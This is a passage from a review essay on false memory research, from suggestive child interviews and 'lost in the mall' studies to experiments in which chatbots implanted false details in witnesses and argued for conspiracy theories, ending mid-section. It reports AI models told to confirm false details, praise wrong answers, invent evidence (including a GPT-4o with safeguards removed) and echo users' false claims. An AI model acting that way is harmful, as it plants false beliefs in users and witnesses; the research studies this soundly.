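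Leichtman and Ceci designed the experiment with a Texas death penalty case in mind. Adults had questioned the main witness, a child, many times, and her mother had often told her that the defendant was a bad man. Twelve days before the planned execution, she swore that she had claimed to be certain because she thought the adults wanted her to be. The defendant eventually went free.

The researchers also showed videotapes of three children from the last group to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. A three-year-old girl said that Sam Stone had thrown things in the air, torn a book, dirtied a bear and brought a second Sam Stone with him. A four-year-old girl correctly said that he had come in, said hello and looked around. The audience rated the three-year-old the most credible of the three and the four-year-old the least. Overall, the professionals' judgements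 were no better than chance.

Leichtman and Ceci chose the tapes, so this test cannot show how often professionals make mistakes. But they got the same result when they showed the tapes to more than 1,500 other mental health professionals. The three-year-old gave the most detail, which probably made her convincing. The audience reliably rejected only one invention, the second Sam Stone.

### Testing the McMartin techniques

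The Sam Stone interviewers misled children, but unlike the McMartin interviewers, they did not insult anyone or say what classmates had reported. In *More than suggestion* (1998), Sena Garven, James Wood and two colleagues tested techniques from the McMartin transcripts on preschool children a week after a stranger had visited their day-care centre.

All the children answered suggestive questions about things the visitor had not done. With half of them, the interviewer also described what other children had supposedly said, praised some answers, called other answers wrong and repeated questions. When a child said no, the interviewer might ask the child to think again or to say what might have happened. Children who were asked only suggestive questions made false accusations in response to 17 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent for children who also faced the McMartin techniques.

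Garven's team sorted the techniques into a four-part model: suggestive questions, social influence (such as saying that other children have already told), reinforcement (praising one answer and disapproving of another) and removal from direct experience (having the child pretend, guess or imagine). The McMartin boy with the alligator puppet was exposed to all four in a single conversation. Schreiber and colleagues later counted much the same techniques in the transcripts.

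The 1998 experiment combined the techniques, so it could not show which ones were responsible for its results. Garven, Wood and Malpass (2000), in *Allegations of wrongdoing*, therefore tested separately the effects of reinforcement and of being told what other witnesses had said. They questioned 120 children aged five to seven about a classroom visitor. Children who received reinforcement made false allegations 35 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the controls. The researchers also asked about fantastic events, such as whether someone had taken the child from school in a helicopter. The controls answered yes to 5 per cent of these questions and the reinforced children to 52 per cent.

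The controls accepted the fantastic claims less often than the ordinary ones, so they could evidently tell that a helicopter ride was unlikely. Children who received reinforcement accepted the fantastic claims more often. An impossible detail in a child's account may therefore come more from the interview than from the child.

In a second interview, the children repeated their allegations even though the praise had stopped. A recording of only that interview would show a child calmly accusing the visitor under no visible pressure. This is a strong reason to record the first interview, which the Michaels investigators did not do.

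*The nature of children's true and false narratives* (Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke, 2002) reports that telling children what others had said did not by itself distort their answers in the 2000 study. This is surprising because the McMartin interviewers relied heavily on other children's reports. But this was one study of children aged five to seven, and in real cases the adults who passed on such reports usually also praised children for agreeing.

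### Pleasing the adult or believing the story

A child who makes a false accusation may believe it or may only be going along with an adult. In *Lie for Me* (2021), children watched a chemist perform a magic show, and an interviewer later bluntly asked them to say that the chemist had broken a test tube. None had mentioned this beforehand, but 34 of the 54 children agreed to say it. A week later, in another conversation, they heard that the first interviewer had made mistakes. After this simple correction, about two-thirds of the 34 withdrew the accusation, presumably because they had only been going along with the interviewer.

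The effects of suggestion are harder to undo when it continues for longer. Bruck and colleagues describe an experiment in which an interviewer met preschool children once a week for 11 weeks and asked them to picture real events and invented ones, such as a hot air balloon ride. The interviewer had them think about what they were wearing, who was with them and how they felt. The children agreed to the invented events more often as the weeks passed. In experiments like this, many children kept insisting that the events had happened even after adults told them otherwise, which suggests that some had come to believe it.

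Young children have also made false reports about events more serious than a torn book. Bruck and colleagues list experiments in which they falsely said that a man had put something "yucky" in their mouth, that someone had touched their private parts, or that a doctor had inserted a finger or a stick into their genitals. In one experiment, however, many children accepted that they had once been lost, but they rarely accepted that they had received an enema, even after two suggestive interviews. Children generally gave accurate accounts to neutral interviewers, even those who asked an occasional leading question, so these experiments give no reason to distrust children in general.

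### What a false account looks like

Professionals often trust accounts that are detailed, spontaneous and consistent. Bruck and colleagues tested these signs with 16 preschool children, whom they interviewed five times about two real events and two made-up ones. In the real events, each child had helped a visitor who tripped and hurt her ankle, and had recently been punished for misbehaving. The made-up events were helping a woman find her lost monkey and seeing a man steal food from the day-care centre. After a neutral first interview, the interviewers used leading questions, praise, pretending and reports of what other children had said for both the real and the made-up events.

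The false stories contained more spontaneous details, more elaboration and more aggressive details than the true ones. The interviewers had carefully kept anything aggressive or fantastic out of their suggestions, so the children must have added the aggression themselves. From one telling to the next, the false stories also gained more new details and were less consistent than the true ones.

This result complicates the New Jersey court's reasoning in the Michaels case, which treated the absence of spontaneous recall as one sign that an interview had tainted a child's account. That absence may still be a fair warning sign, but spontaneous recall offers little reassurance if suggested stories are at least as spontaneous as true ones. With only 16 children, the experiment is better evidence against relying on spontaneity than for any new rule for spotting false stories.

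Bizarre details do not prove an account false either. Constance Dalenberg found more implausible or exaggerated claims among children whose abuse was well established than among children whose abuse was doubtful. Bruck and colleagues doubt the finding, because Dalenberg compared existing cases and had to judge in which ones the abuse was certain. Still, a frightened child may misunderstand real abuse or use fantasy to cope with it, and so describe events that could not have happened.

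### Lost in the mall

Many adults in therapy during the panic said they could see the abuse in their minds. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether an adult could come to remember a whole event that had never happened. They recruited 24 people and asked an older relative of each for true stories from the person's childhood.

Each participant received a booklet with three true childhood stories supplied by a relative and one story the researchers had invented. The invented story described the participant, aged about five, getting lost in a shopping mall, crying, and being reunited with the family after an elderly woman helped. The relative supplied convincing details, such as where the family shopped, and confirmed that the participant had never been lost in this way. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each event and then discussed it in two interviews.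 Six of the 24, or 25 per cent, reported full or partial memories of getting lost. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof", meaning evidence that such false memories can form, rather than an estimate of how common they are in the population.

The "lost in the mall" study became one of the most cited in psychology, and lawyers often relied on it in abuse cases. Critics pointed out that it was small and that the researchers had not explained how they decided what counted as a partial memory. In *Lost in the Mall Again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated it in Ireland with 123 people, after publishing their analysis plan. They excluded 63 others because a relative thought the person might really have been lost.

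On first reading the booklet, 15 per cent of participants reported some memory of the false event. The share rose to 19 per cent in the first interview and 35 per cent in the second, a week or two later. One participant remembered nothing at first, but in the second interview described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt, and reported having "snapshots of it in my head".

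Participants were more cautious about their own memories than the researchers were. Just before learning the purpose of the study, 14 per cent said they remembered the event, and another 52 per cent said they believed it had happened but did not remember it. When the researchers told them that one story was false, 85 per cent correctly picked out the shopping trip. This may have been fairly easy to do by elimination, because families had often talked about the true events.

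Eight of the 17 people who said they remembered the event had already reported a memory when they first read the booklet, so the interviews seem to have added only nine. The 35 per cent figure therefore looks too high as an estimate of the interviews' effect, although the booklet was itself a suggestion and carried a relative's authority.

Murphy and colleagues also gave 1,006 mock jurors extracts from transcripts of the second interviews. The jurors thought the speaker was remembering the false event in 39 per cent of cases. When the speaker claimed to remember it, 70 per cent of jurors believed it had happened, but 58 per cent believed this even when the speaker neither remembered nor believed it. Jurors tended to accept a plausible story almost regardless of what the speaker thought.

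### When a report counts as a memory

The rate of false memories depends heavily on how judges define them. Murphy and colleagues counted a memory as full when a participant clearly and substantially remembered the event, even if some minor details were missing, and as partial when the participant remembered some part of it, however small. Guesses such as "I suppose my mam would have been upset" did not count. Two researchers judged each report independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By these definitions, 8 per cent of participants had full memories and 27 per cent had partial ones.

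In *A mega-analysis of memory reports* (2017), Alan Scoboria and colleagues tried to put earlier studies on a common footing. They collected transcripts from eight experiments with 423 participants in total and had new judges score every report on the same seven points. The judges looked at whether the person:

- accepted the suggestion
- avoided rejecting it later
- added details that the researchers had not supplied
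- described images
- gave a coherent account
- expressed emotion
- said that they remembered

By this measure 30.4 per cent of participants had false memories, which Murphy and colleagues break down as 11 per cent robust, 11 per cent full and 9 per cent partial. Another 23 per cent accepted the event to some degree but did not remember it. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1 per cent when the suggestion included details from the person's own life and the researchers asked the person to imagine the event but did not show a doctored photograph of it. A therapist who has heard a client's life history and uses guided imagery meets all three conditions.

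In a famous study, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) reported that 70 per cent of students came to remember committing a crime in adolescence, such as theft or assault, that had never happened. The interviewers used long pauses, social pressure, claims of solid evidence and mental imagery exercises. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) objected that the figure included students who had only accepted the story or speculated about it. When they applied two established scoring methods to the same reports, the rate fell to between 26 and 30 per cent. That is close to the usual result in such studies, but still remarkable for a crime that involved contact with the police.

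### How many false memories are really false

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews have argued that researchers overstate these findings. Their 2017 review of memory-planting experiments, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, concluded that on average 47 per cent of participants had some experience of recollection but only about 15 per cent were likely to have a full memory. They argued that courts should hear the lower figure and know that researchers' ratings may differ from participants' own reports.

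In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin examined the 43 Irish participants whom the replication had classed as having false memories. They looked for six core details of the invented story, such as getting lost, crying and meeting an elderly woman. On average, participants clearly recalled fewer than two. Twenty per cent of those classed as having full memories did not recall being lost, and neither did 58 per cent of those classed as having partial ones. About half the participants described a similar real experience, such as getting lost somewhere else. After setting aside these cases, Andrews and Brewin put the rate of false memory at perhaps 4 per cent, or about five people out of 123.

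In defence of the research, Kimberley Wade, Loftus and colleagues argued in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that all memory is reconstructive, so a false memory will contain pieces of real ones, and a true memory will have gaps and mistakes. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, also defending the research, objected to how the details were counted. The six details included the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned, and the method gave the name of the mall as much weight as the fact of being lost. They also thought that even 4 per cent would matter in practice. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews the exchange and concludes that it does not undermine the main finding that a false memory can be planted.

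Andrews and Brewin are right that a rate of 35 per cent should not go before a jury without explanation. Some of those 43 people had barely any memory of the event, and because getting lost is common, nobody can rule out that others were recalling a real occasion that the relative had forgotten. But suggestion can also do harm by changing the memory of a real event. Someone who once got lost in a park might come to remember it as happening in a named shop with a kind old woman. In the ritual abuse cases, a person whom a relative really had abused might similarly have come to remember robes, candles and strangers, and so have falsely accused the strangers.

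### From a shopping trip to years of abuse

A more basic objection is that getting lost once is nothing like years of abuse by a parent. Getting lost is an ordinary event that most people can picture happening to them. Plausibility matters, since children in the enema experiment resisted the less likely suggestion. Researchers have since planted memories of more unusual and distressing events. After three interviews, 26 per cent of the students in one Canadian experiment reported complete false memories of events such as a serious animal attack, and another 30 per cent reported partial ones. The students found these memories less vivid than real ones and were less confident of them. None of these experiments involved a repeated event that would overturn a person's whole view of their family.

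Researchers cannot ethically close this gap, because they would have to try to plant memories of sexual abuse. Murphy and colleagues asked relatives not to supply traumatic stories, and Bruck and colleagues used a real punishment because they could not ethically stage an unpleasant event for children. In 1999 Lynn Crook and Martha Dean called even the mall study a breach of professional ethics. Most participants in the Irish study, however, were positive about taking part. Drouin and colleagues followed them up after the researchers had explained the deception, and report in *Unringing the bell* (2024) that the explanation worked for the vast majority.

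Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, ask whether laboratory definitions of false memory can apply to real disputes about child abuse. The events suggested in the laboratory are milder than abuse, but participants also face less pressure to remember them. Irish participants had two interviews of 20 to 30 minutes, while Lawrence Pazder spent more than 600 hours with Michelle Smith. The experiments cannot show whether that much more suggestion would produce false memories of much less plausible events.

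The ritual abuse cases supply some of the missing evidence. Many patients remembered, apparently sincerely, murders of which police found no trace. At least some of these memories must have been false, including memories of repeated and horrifying events involving close relatives. The experiments make suggestion a credible explanation, but they do not establish that it produced any particular memory. A defence lawyer who cites the mall study shows only that false memory is possible.

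### The dispute over repressed memory

The experiments did not settle the argument over recovered memories, partly because the two sides have been arguing about a different claim from the one the experiments tested. *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* (2022) defines repressed memory as the idea that the mind unconsciously blocks overwhelming experiences from conscious inspection. Most memory researchers doubted both that such a block exists and the methods, such as hypnosis, that therapists used to lift it.

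Both sides can accept that people sometimes forget abuse and later remember it. A child may not understand an act as abuse at the time, may avoid thinking about it, or may forget it, and a place or a news story can bring it back decades later. On this view, a recovered memory is an ordinary memory that someone had not thought about for a long time. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* (2023) links recovered memories to involuntary memories, which come to mind without an attempt to recall them. According to the paper, false recovered memories typically come from another person's suggestion, often after several attempts to recover a memory.

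In surveys, clinicians and researchers still disagree about repressed memory. In *Are the "Memory Wars" Over?* (2014), Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that mainstream clinicians believed in it less than their counterparts had in the 1990s. But practising therapists were still considerably more likely to believe in it than research psychologists, and belief was common among undergraduates. In 2021, Patihis and colleagues reported the answers of 17 memory experts, who were more sceptical than practitioners, students or the public. A few kept an open mind, but all of them stressed the danger of memory distortion. The sample was small, but Drouin and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, also report that most memory experts doubt that repression often occurs.

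Some of this disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. A therapist who agrees that people repress traumatic memories might mean that an unconscious block keeps them out of mind or that patients deliberately push painful thoughts away. Henry Otgaar and colleagues argued in *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists* (2021) that many people believe in the unconscious kind.

The question matters because a therapist's theory of memory affects treatment. A therapist who thinks painful memories can fade and return may wait to see what a patient says, while one who thinks the mind hides abuse has a reason to look for it. Hypnosis, repeated sessions and guided imagery then seem reasonable, although they include much of what experimenters used to produce false memories.

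### Ingredients that recur

Several ingredients appear again and again in these experiments, but the evidence for them is not equally strong.

Repetition is among the best-supported causes of error in children's reports. Children asked the same specific question twice often change their answer, apparently because they assume their first answer was wrong. In an experiment that Bruck and colleagues describe, a male paediatrician gave five-year-olds an injection, and a year later they were interviewed about it four times. Those who repeatedly heard misleading details came to say that a female research assistant had given the injection, while those who had neutral interviews remained accurate. Repeated neutral interviews can also lead to errors if they continue for long enough. When children were interviewed about an emergency room visit, the new details they gave after six months were more often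 right than wrong, but those they gave after one and two years were as likely to be wrong as right.

Imagining an event can contribute to false memories in both children and adults. People asked to picture doing something in childhood, such as breaking a window, often become more confident that they did it, probably because they mistake a clear mental image for something they saw. The more often they return to the image, the more familiar and detailed it becomes. Murphy and colleagues think that encouraging participants to imagine and speculate may explain why the rate of false memories rose between interviews in their study but stayed level in Loftus and Pickrell's.

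The clearest evidence that praise has an independent effect comes from children, because Garven and colleagues varied it separately. The mall experiments did not. Their interviewers were friendly and pressed for more, and participants could tell that they were expected to remember. Praise may matter less for adults, or it may have received less study.

Authority makes the other factors more effective. Young children follow suggestions more readily when the interviewer has high status, and an unfamiliar adult gains status just by claiming to know what happened. In the mall study, the authority came from a parent or older relative who had supposedly been there. Therapists' authority comes from their professional status, and researchers have since put AI interviewers in the same position.

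Telling people what others said has had the least consistent effects. In the 2000 experiment, telling a child what classmates had said had no effect by itself. In the mall studies, someone else's report made up almost all of the suggestion and persuaded a majority of the Irish participants that the event had happened or that they remembered it. The classmates were other five- to seven-year-olds, while the adults believed the story came from a relative who knew more about their early childhood than they did. What others say seems to have more influence when the listener has no memory to check it against, as was true of most adults who entered therapy without any memory of abuse.

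## Experiments on AI and false memory

In 2024, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, tested whether a chatbot questioning adult witnesses could mislead them about something they had just seen, and whether it would mislead them more than a written questionnaire (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*). Several research groups have since run related experiments.

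### The robbery video

Two hundred people watched a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 50:

- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot.
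- The scripted group answered the same questions from a chatbot that simply moved on after each reply.
- The generative group answered the same questions from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which also commented on their answers.

The researchers told both chatbot groups they were talking to an AI police chatbot. After another short break, everyone took a memory test, answering each question on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details as a false memory. Nearly all the participants retook the test a week later.

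| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of users. On average, people in the generative group accepted 1.8 of the five false details on the first day, compared with 0.5 in the control group. The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the survey did, so the chat format by itself seems to add little.

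The false memories from the generative chatbot were still present a week later, as Chan and colleagues stress, but the control group's errors nearly doubled in that time, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. Control participants had encountered the false details only in the test questions, which asked, for example, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. A week later, some of them may have remembered the tattoo but forgotten that it came from a question.

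People in the generative group also scored about twice as high as the control group for confidence in their false memories, and they still scored higher a week later. But a "yes" answer earned a confidence score of 1, 2 or 3, and three of the four group averages on the first day were below 1, so the averages must include zeros, presumably from people who had no false memories. A group with more false memories would then score higher even if each person was no more certain, so the confidence result partly reflects the number of false memories.

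The test also cannot distinguish remembering from believing. A participant who now pictures a tattoo would answer "yes", and so would one who thinks the police must know there was a tattoo. In the Irish mall study, far more people believed the invented event than said they remembered it, and the same may be true here.

### What the chatbot said after each answer

The scripted and generative chatbots asked the same questions, so the likely cause of the difference between them is the feedback. When a participant agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers dropped off the car, the GPT-4 chatbot replied that this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and possibly the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. As Loftus says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers,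 you're going to affect them." Garven and colleagues had already isolated praise as a cause of children's false allegations, and the chatbot experiment suggests that something similar works on adults.

The experiment does not show which part of the feedback mattered. The chatbot confirmed false details, repeated them, embellished them, praised people for accepting them and challenged their doubts. When one participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The researchers had told GPT-4 to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said", which is very close to what the McMartin interviewers told children about their classmates.

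The chatbot in Chan and colleagues' experiment pressed the same five details on every participant, as an interviewer with a fixed theory would. The researchers call sycophancy a critical factor in their results, but a sycophantic chatbot would have given way when the participant doubted the tattoo. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AI interviewers that someone has set up badly or dishonestly than about flattering assistants.

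An earlier experiment with human interviewers, which Chan and colleagues cite, provides better evidence on flattery. Witnesses formed more false memories of details they had made up when the interviewer confirmed those details. When a chatbot confirms a user's guess, the user is in much the same position.

### Misleading articles and edited pictures

The same group also studied a chatbot that slipped false details into an otherwise accurate discussion. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of the article, some discussed it with a chatbot running on OpenAI's later GPT-4o model, and a control group did neither. The summaries and chatbots were either honest or misleading. Participants then said whether particular points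 had appeared in the original article.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The evidence on misleading summaries is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the summaries increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

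The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in what they recalled, whereas people in the robbery study were more confident in their false memories. Perhaps a chatbot that contradicts what someone has just read makes them unsure of everything, while one that praises their answers reassures them, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

Before the article experiment, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran one with pictures, reported in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). Two hundred people had two minutes to look through 24 photographs, about five seconds each. They then played Pac-Man and saw a second set. For some groups, the researchers had used AI to alter half of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. They also turned some sets into five-second videos.

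The researchers then asked about the original photographs. The control group, which saw the originals twice, gave false answers about the 12 pictures chosen for editing 18.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 31.4 per cent for people who saw the edited pictures and 38.7 per cent for those who saw videos made from them. The groups did equally well on the other 12 pictures, so the edits probably caused the difference.

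Every picture in the second set was labelled as AI-enhanced, and participants knew they were looking at filtered versions. The labels did not prevent the errors, although they did not say what had changed. People who were more sceptical of the media and official information did not do significantly better. The test followed immediately, so the experiment does not show whether the errors lasted.

### Studies by other groups

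Nobody seems to have repeated the robbery interview with GPT-4 or a newer model. Two 2026 studies by other groups support the broader finding that inaccurate AI text can change what people remember, but both used written reports instead of conversations.

Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington showed people an animated road accident in which a red car hit a pedestrian. A day later, participants read a short account of it. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that accuracy was 84 per cent after accurate accounts and 45 per cent after misleading ones. *ChatGPT peut modifier vos souvenirs* (Adrien, 2026) reports that a single false item was enough to alter someone's memory of the scene. The Russian news report *Искусственный интеллект меняет восприятие памяти человека* (Monavista, 2026) says that there were 331 participants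 and that the errors were deliberate.

This effect is much larger than that of the misleading summaries in the MIT study. One likely reason is that the MIT participants read their summaries soon after the article, when they could still notice a mistake, while the others had a day to forget. Delay matters for real witnesses, who often read or sign a statement long after the event.

Police forces already use AI to write incident reports. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors damaged people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Asking readers to look for errors, or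 showing them footage from an officer's body camera, largely prevented the harm. Unlike the label in the picture experiment, these remedies direct attention to specific errors or to the original evidence.

The MIT Media Lab, summarising its own three experiments, claims that AI has an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. None of the experiments included a human interviewer, so they do not show that AI distorts memory more than people do. Chan and colleagues themselves mention an earlier study in which a social robot that gave wrong information misled people about as much as a human did. AI may still do more harm in total because it reaches more people.

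### Chatbots without special instructions

In the MIT conversation experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to mislead people. The results show what happens when a chatbot plants a false detail and defends it, but not how often an ordinary chatbot does this. The number of false memories an ordinary chatbot causes would depend heavily on that frequency. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot introduced one false detail in every ten witness interviews and defended it as hard as the MIT chatbot did. At the same-day rate of about 26 extra false memories per 100 planted details, about one interview in forty would leave a witness with an extra false memory.

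The closest test of an ordinary chatbot comes from Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*. They showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery, waited 15 minutes, and asked them to write a witness statement with help from GPT. They compared a default version of GPT, given no special instructions, with one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, participants answered questions about the video.

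People using the default version developed their own ways of using it, such as asking for details they might have missed or treating it as a memory coach. Those who thought they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered matched their actual recall more closely. People using the default version judged the intruder more harshly.

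This study was small, and every participant used GPT, so it cannot show how many errors people would have made on their own. But asking a chatbot for missing details is risky. The chatbot in this study apparently had only the participant's account to work from, so any detail it added would have been a guess.

Chatbots invent details about real people's lives. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes a professional author who used a chatbot to draft 366 diary-style entries, giving it little more than a template and a quotation for each day. The author then checked the scenes against records of their life and found no confirmation for 96.7 per cent of them, though a few of these may have been true. The chatbot had so little information that it could hardly avoid inventing scenes. The relevant question is whether people later mistake such scenes for memories.

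A separate problem is that models sometimes agree with a user's own false claims. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that when a user kept repeating a false statement, seven models affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their responses, depending on the model. A model can use its training to check a claim that a square has five sides, but not a claim about what happened in someone's bedroom in 1985, so it could agree with the second kind of claim at a quite different rate. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that test whether an assistant goes along with a user's references to past conversations that never took place.

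### Memories of one's own life

The participants in these studies remembered a stranger's robbery, an article, a set of pictures or an accident. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot can give someone a false memory of their own childhood. This gap matters because some helpline reports of ritual abuse now mention ChatGPT.

The effect may be smaller for memories of one's own life, because people know their lives better than they know a two-minute video, and a chatbot cannot claim to have been there, as the relatives in the mall studies did. But people remember little of early childhood. Someone who spends weeks discussing it with a chatbot may well supply personal details. If the chatbot then invites them to picture the scene, it creates the conditions in which the memory-planting studies found their highest rates of false memory.

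Research on doctored images gives some indirect evidence. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reports that doctored photographs have a small but consistent effect on people's beliefs about past events, and that there are some signs that doctored videos can distort people's beliefs about their own past actions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest studying people who use AI to edit their own photographs, since they may eventually forget the edits. *Remember You* (2026) examines how people use "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died, to reconstruct memories of that person.

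An experiment on false childhood memories would now be fairly easy to run. Researchers used to ask parents which events had really happened, but PsyPost's *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* describes an online method that relies on participants' own first answers instead. In that study, 855 people went through a list of 20 childhood events, including losing a toy and nearly drowning. After collecting such answers, researchers could have a chatbot suggest false events, though only fairly mild ones.

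### How long the belief lasts

The longest follow-up in these experiments came one week after a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes. A false detail that lasts a week is more than a momentary error, but it is far from the conviction of a patient who cut off her parents or of Paul Ingram, who defended an invented scene for hours.

*The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* reviews research on people who later withdrew their recovered memories of abuse. Many said their therapists had suggested that they had been abused and had repressed the memory. For some, therapy also gave them a story that explained their suffering. A robber's tattoo, by contrast, explained nothing about participants' lives, so they had little reason to hold on to the memory or be upset at losing it.

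Chan and colleagues did not challenge people's false answers. In the Sam Stone experiment, Leichtman and Ceci gently challenged children who claimed to have seen Stone misbehave, and many withdrew the claim. Challenging adults in the same way after several weeks of conversation with a chatbot would show how many believed their false answers and how many had only gone along with the chatbot.

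## Experiments on AI persuasion and agreement

The memory experiments tested what people recalled of something they had seen or read. Other experiments have tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's beliefs about the world, and what happens to new beliefs after correction. In most of them, researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds, so the results bear mainly on deliberate misuse. A few used chatbots that simply took the user's side, which is much closer to ordinary use.

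### Arguing for and against the same theory

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent. Belief was still lower two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The result raised the worry that the same method would also strengthen such beliefs.

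Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test how talking to a chatbot changes belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model restated it in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory, and asked for the rating again immediately after the conversation. The researchers later fact-checked the theories and found that 91 per cent were false.

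The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with virtually all its safeguards removed by further training, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Participants' confidence in the theory started at about 55. On average, it rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. Half of the conversations lasted about five minutes or less.

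Sixteen per cent of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of the misleading group. The misleading chatbot mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some merit, while the debunking chatbot led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

Participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative and rated the two chatbots as equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgement while the misleading one affirmed it. However, when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, participants rated the debunking chatbot higher. The researchers do not explain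 the reversal. The preference for the misleading chatbot may be specific to GPT-4o, which the first three experiments used.

In the second experiment, 814 people talked to GPT-4o with its standard safeguards, which made almost no difference. When the researchers told the model to promote the theory, it tried to in 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

### Correcting the belief afterwards

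To avoid leaving participants with false beliefs, the researchers showed everyone who had talked to a misleading chatbot a notice that it might have used false or fabricated information. These participants then had a second conversation with an AI model that had the full transcript of the first and rebutted the false claims in it one by one.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. The result was similar with the standard GPT-4o. One participant in that experiment was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the idea, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

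These conditions favoured correction. The new belief was only minutes old, so nobody had yet told a relative about it or acted on it. The correcting program could target the specific false claims, and people had just read that they had probably been misled, which may have made them feel they should change their answer. In ordinary life nobody issues such a notice, and usually only the user and the company have the transcript. The result therefore suggests that a quick correction works, but it provides little evidence about a belief that someone has held for months or that has already ended a friendship.

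### Telling the chatbot to use only true claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues withdrew the standard GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8 per cent to 5.9 per cent, according to an AI fact-checker with web access.

Belief rose by 4.6 points in the promoting group, about two-thirds less than in the first experiment. Debunking lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before.

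The rise was smaller for two reasons. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest it did argue for the theory, but with only about 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. Based on these figures, the conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory seem to account for about three of the seven points by which the constraint reduced the standard model's effect, and weaker arguments for the other four.

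This comparison uses separately recruited groups, and participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two. Differences between the samples could therefore explain part of the result, but probably not much of it, because debunking had the same effect on all three groups and age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

### How true facts can mislead

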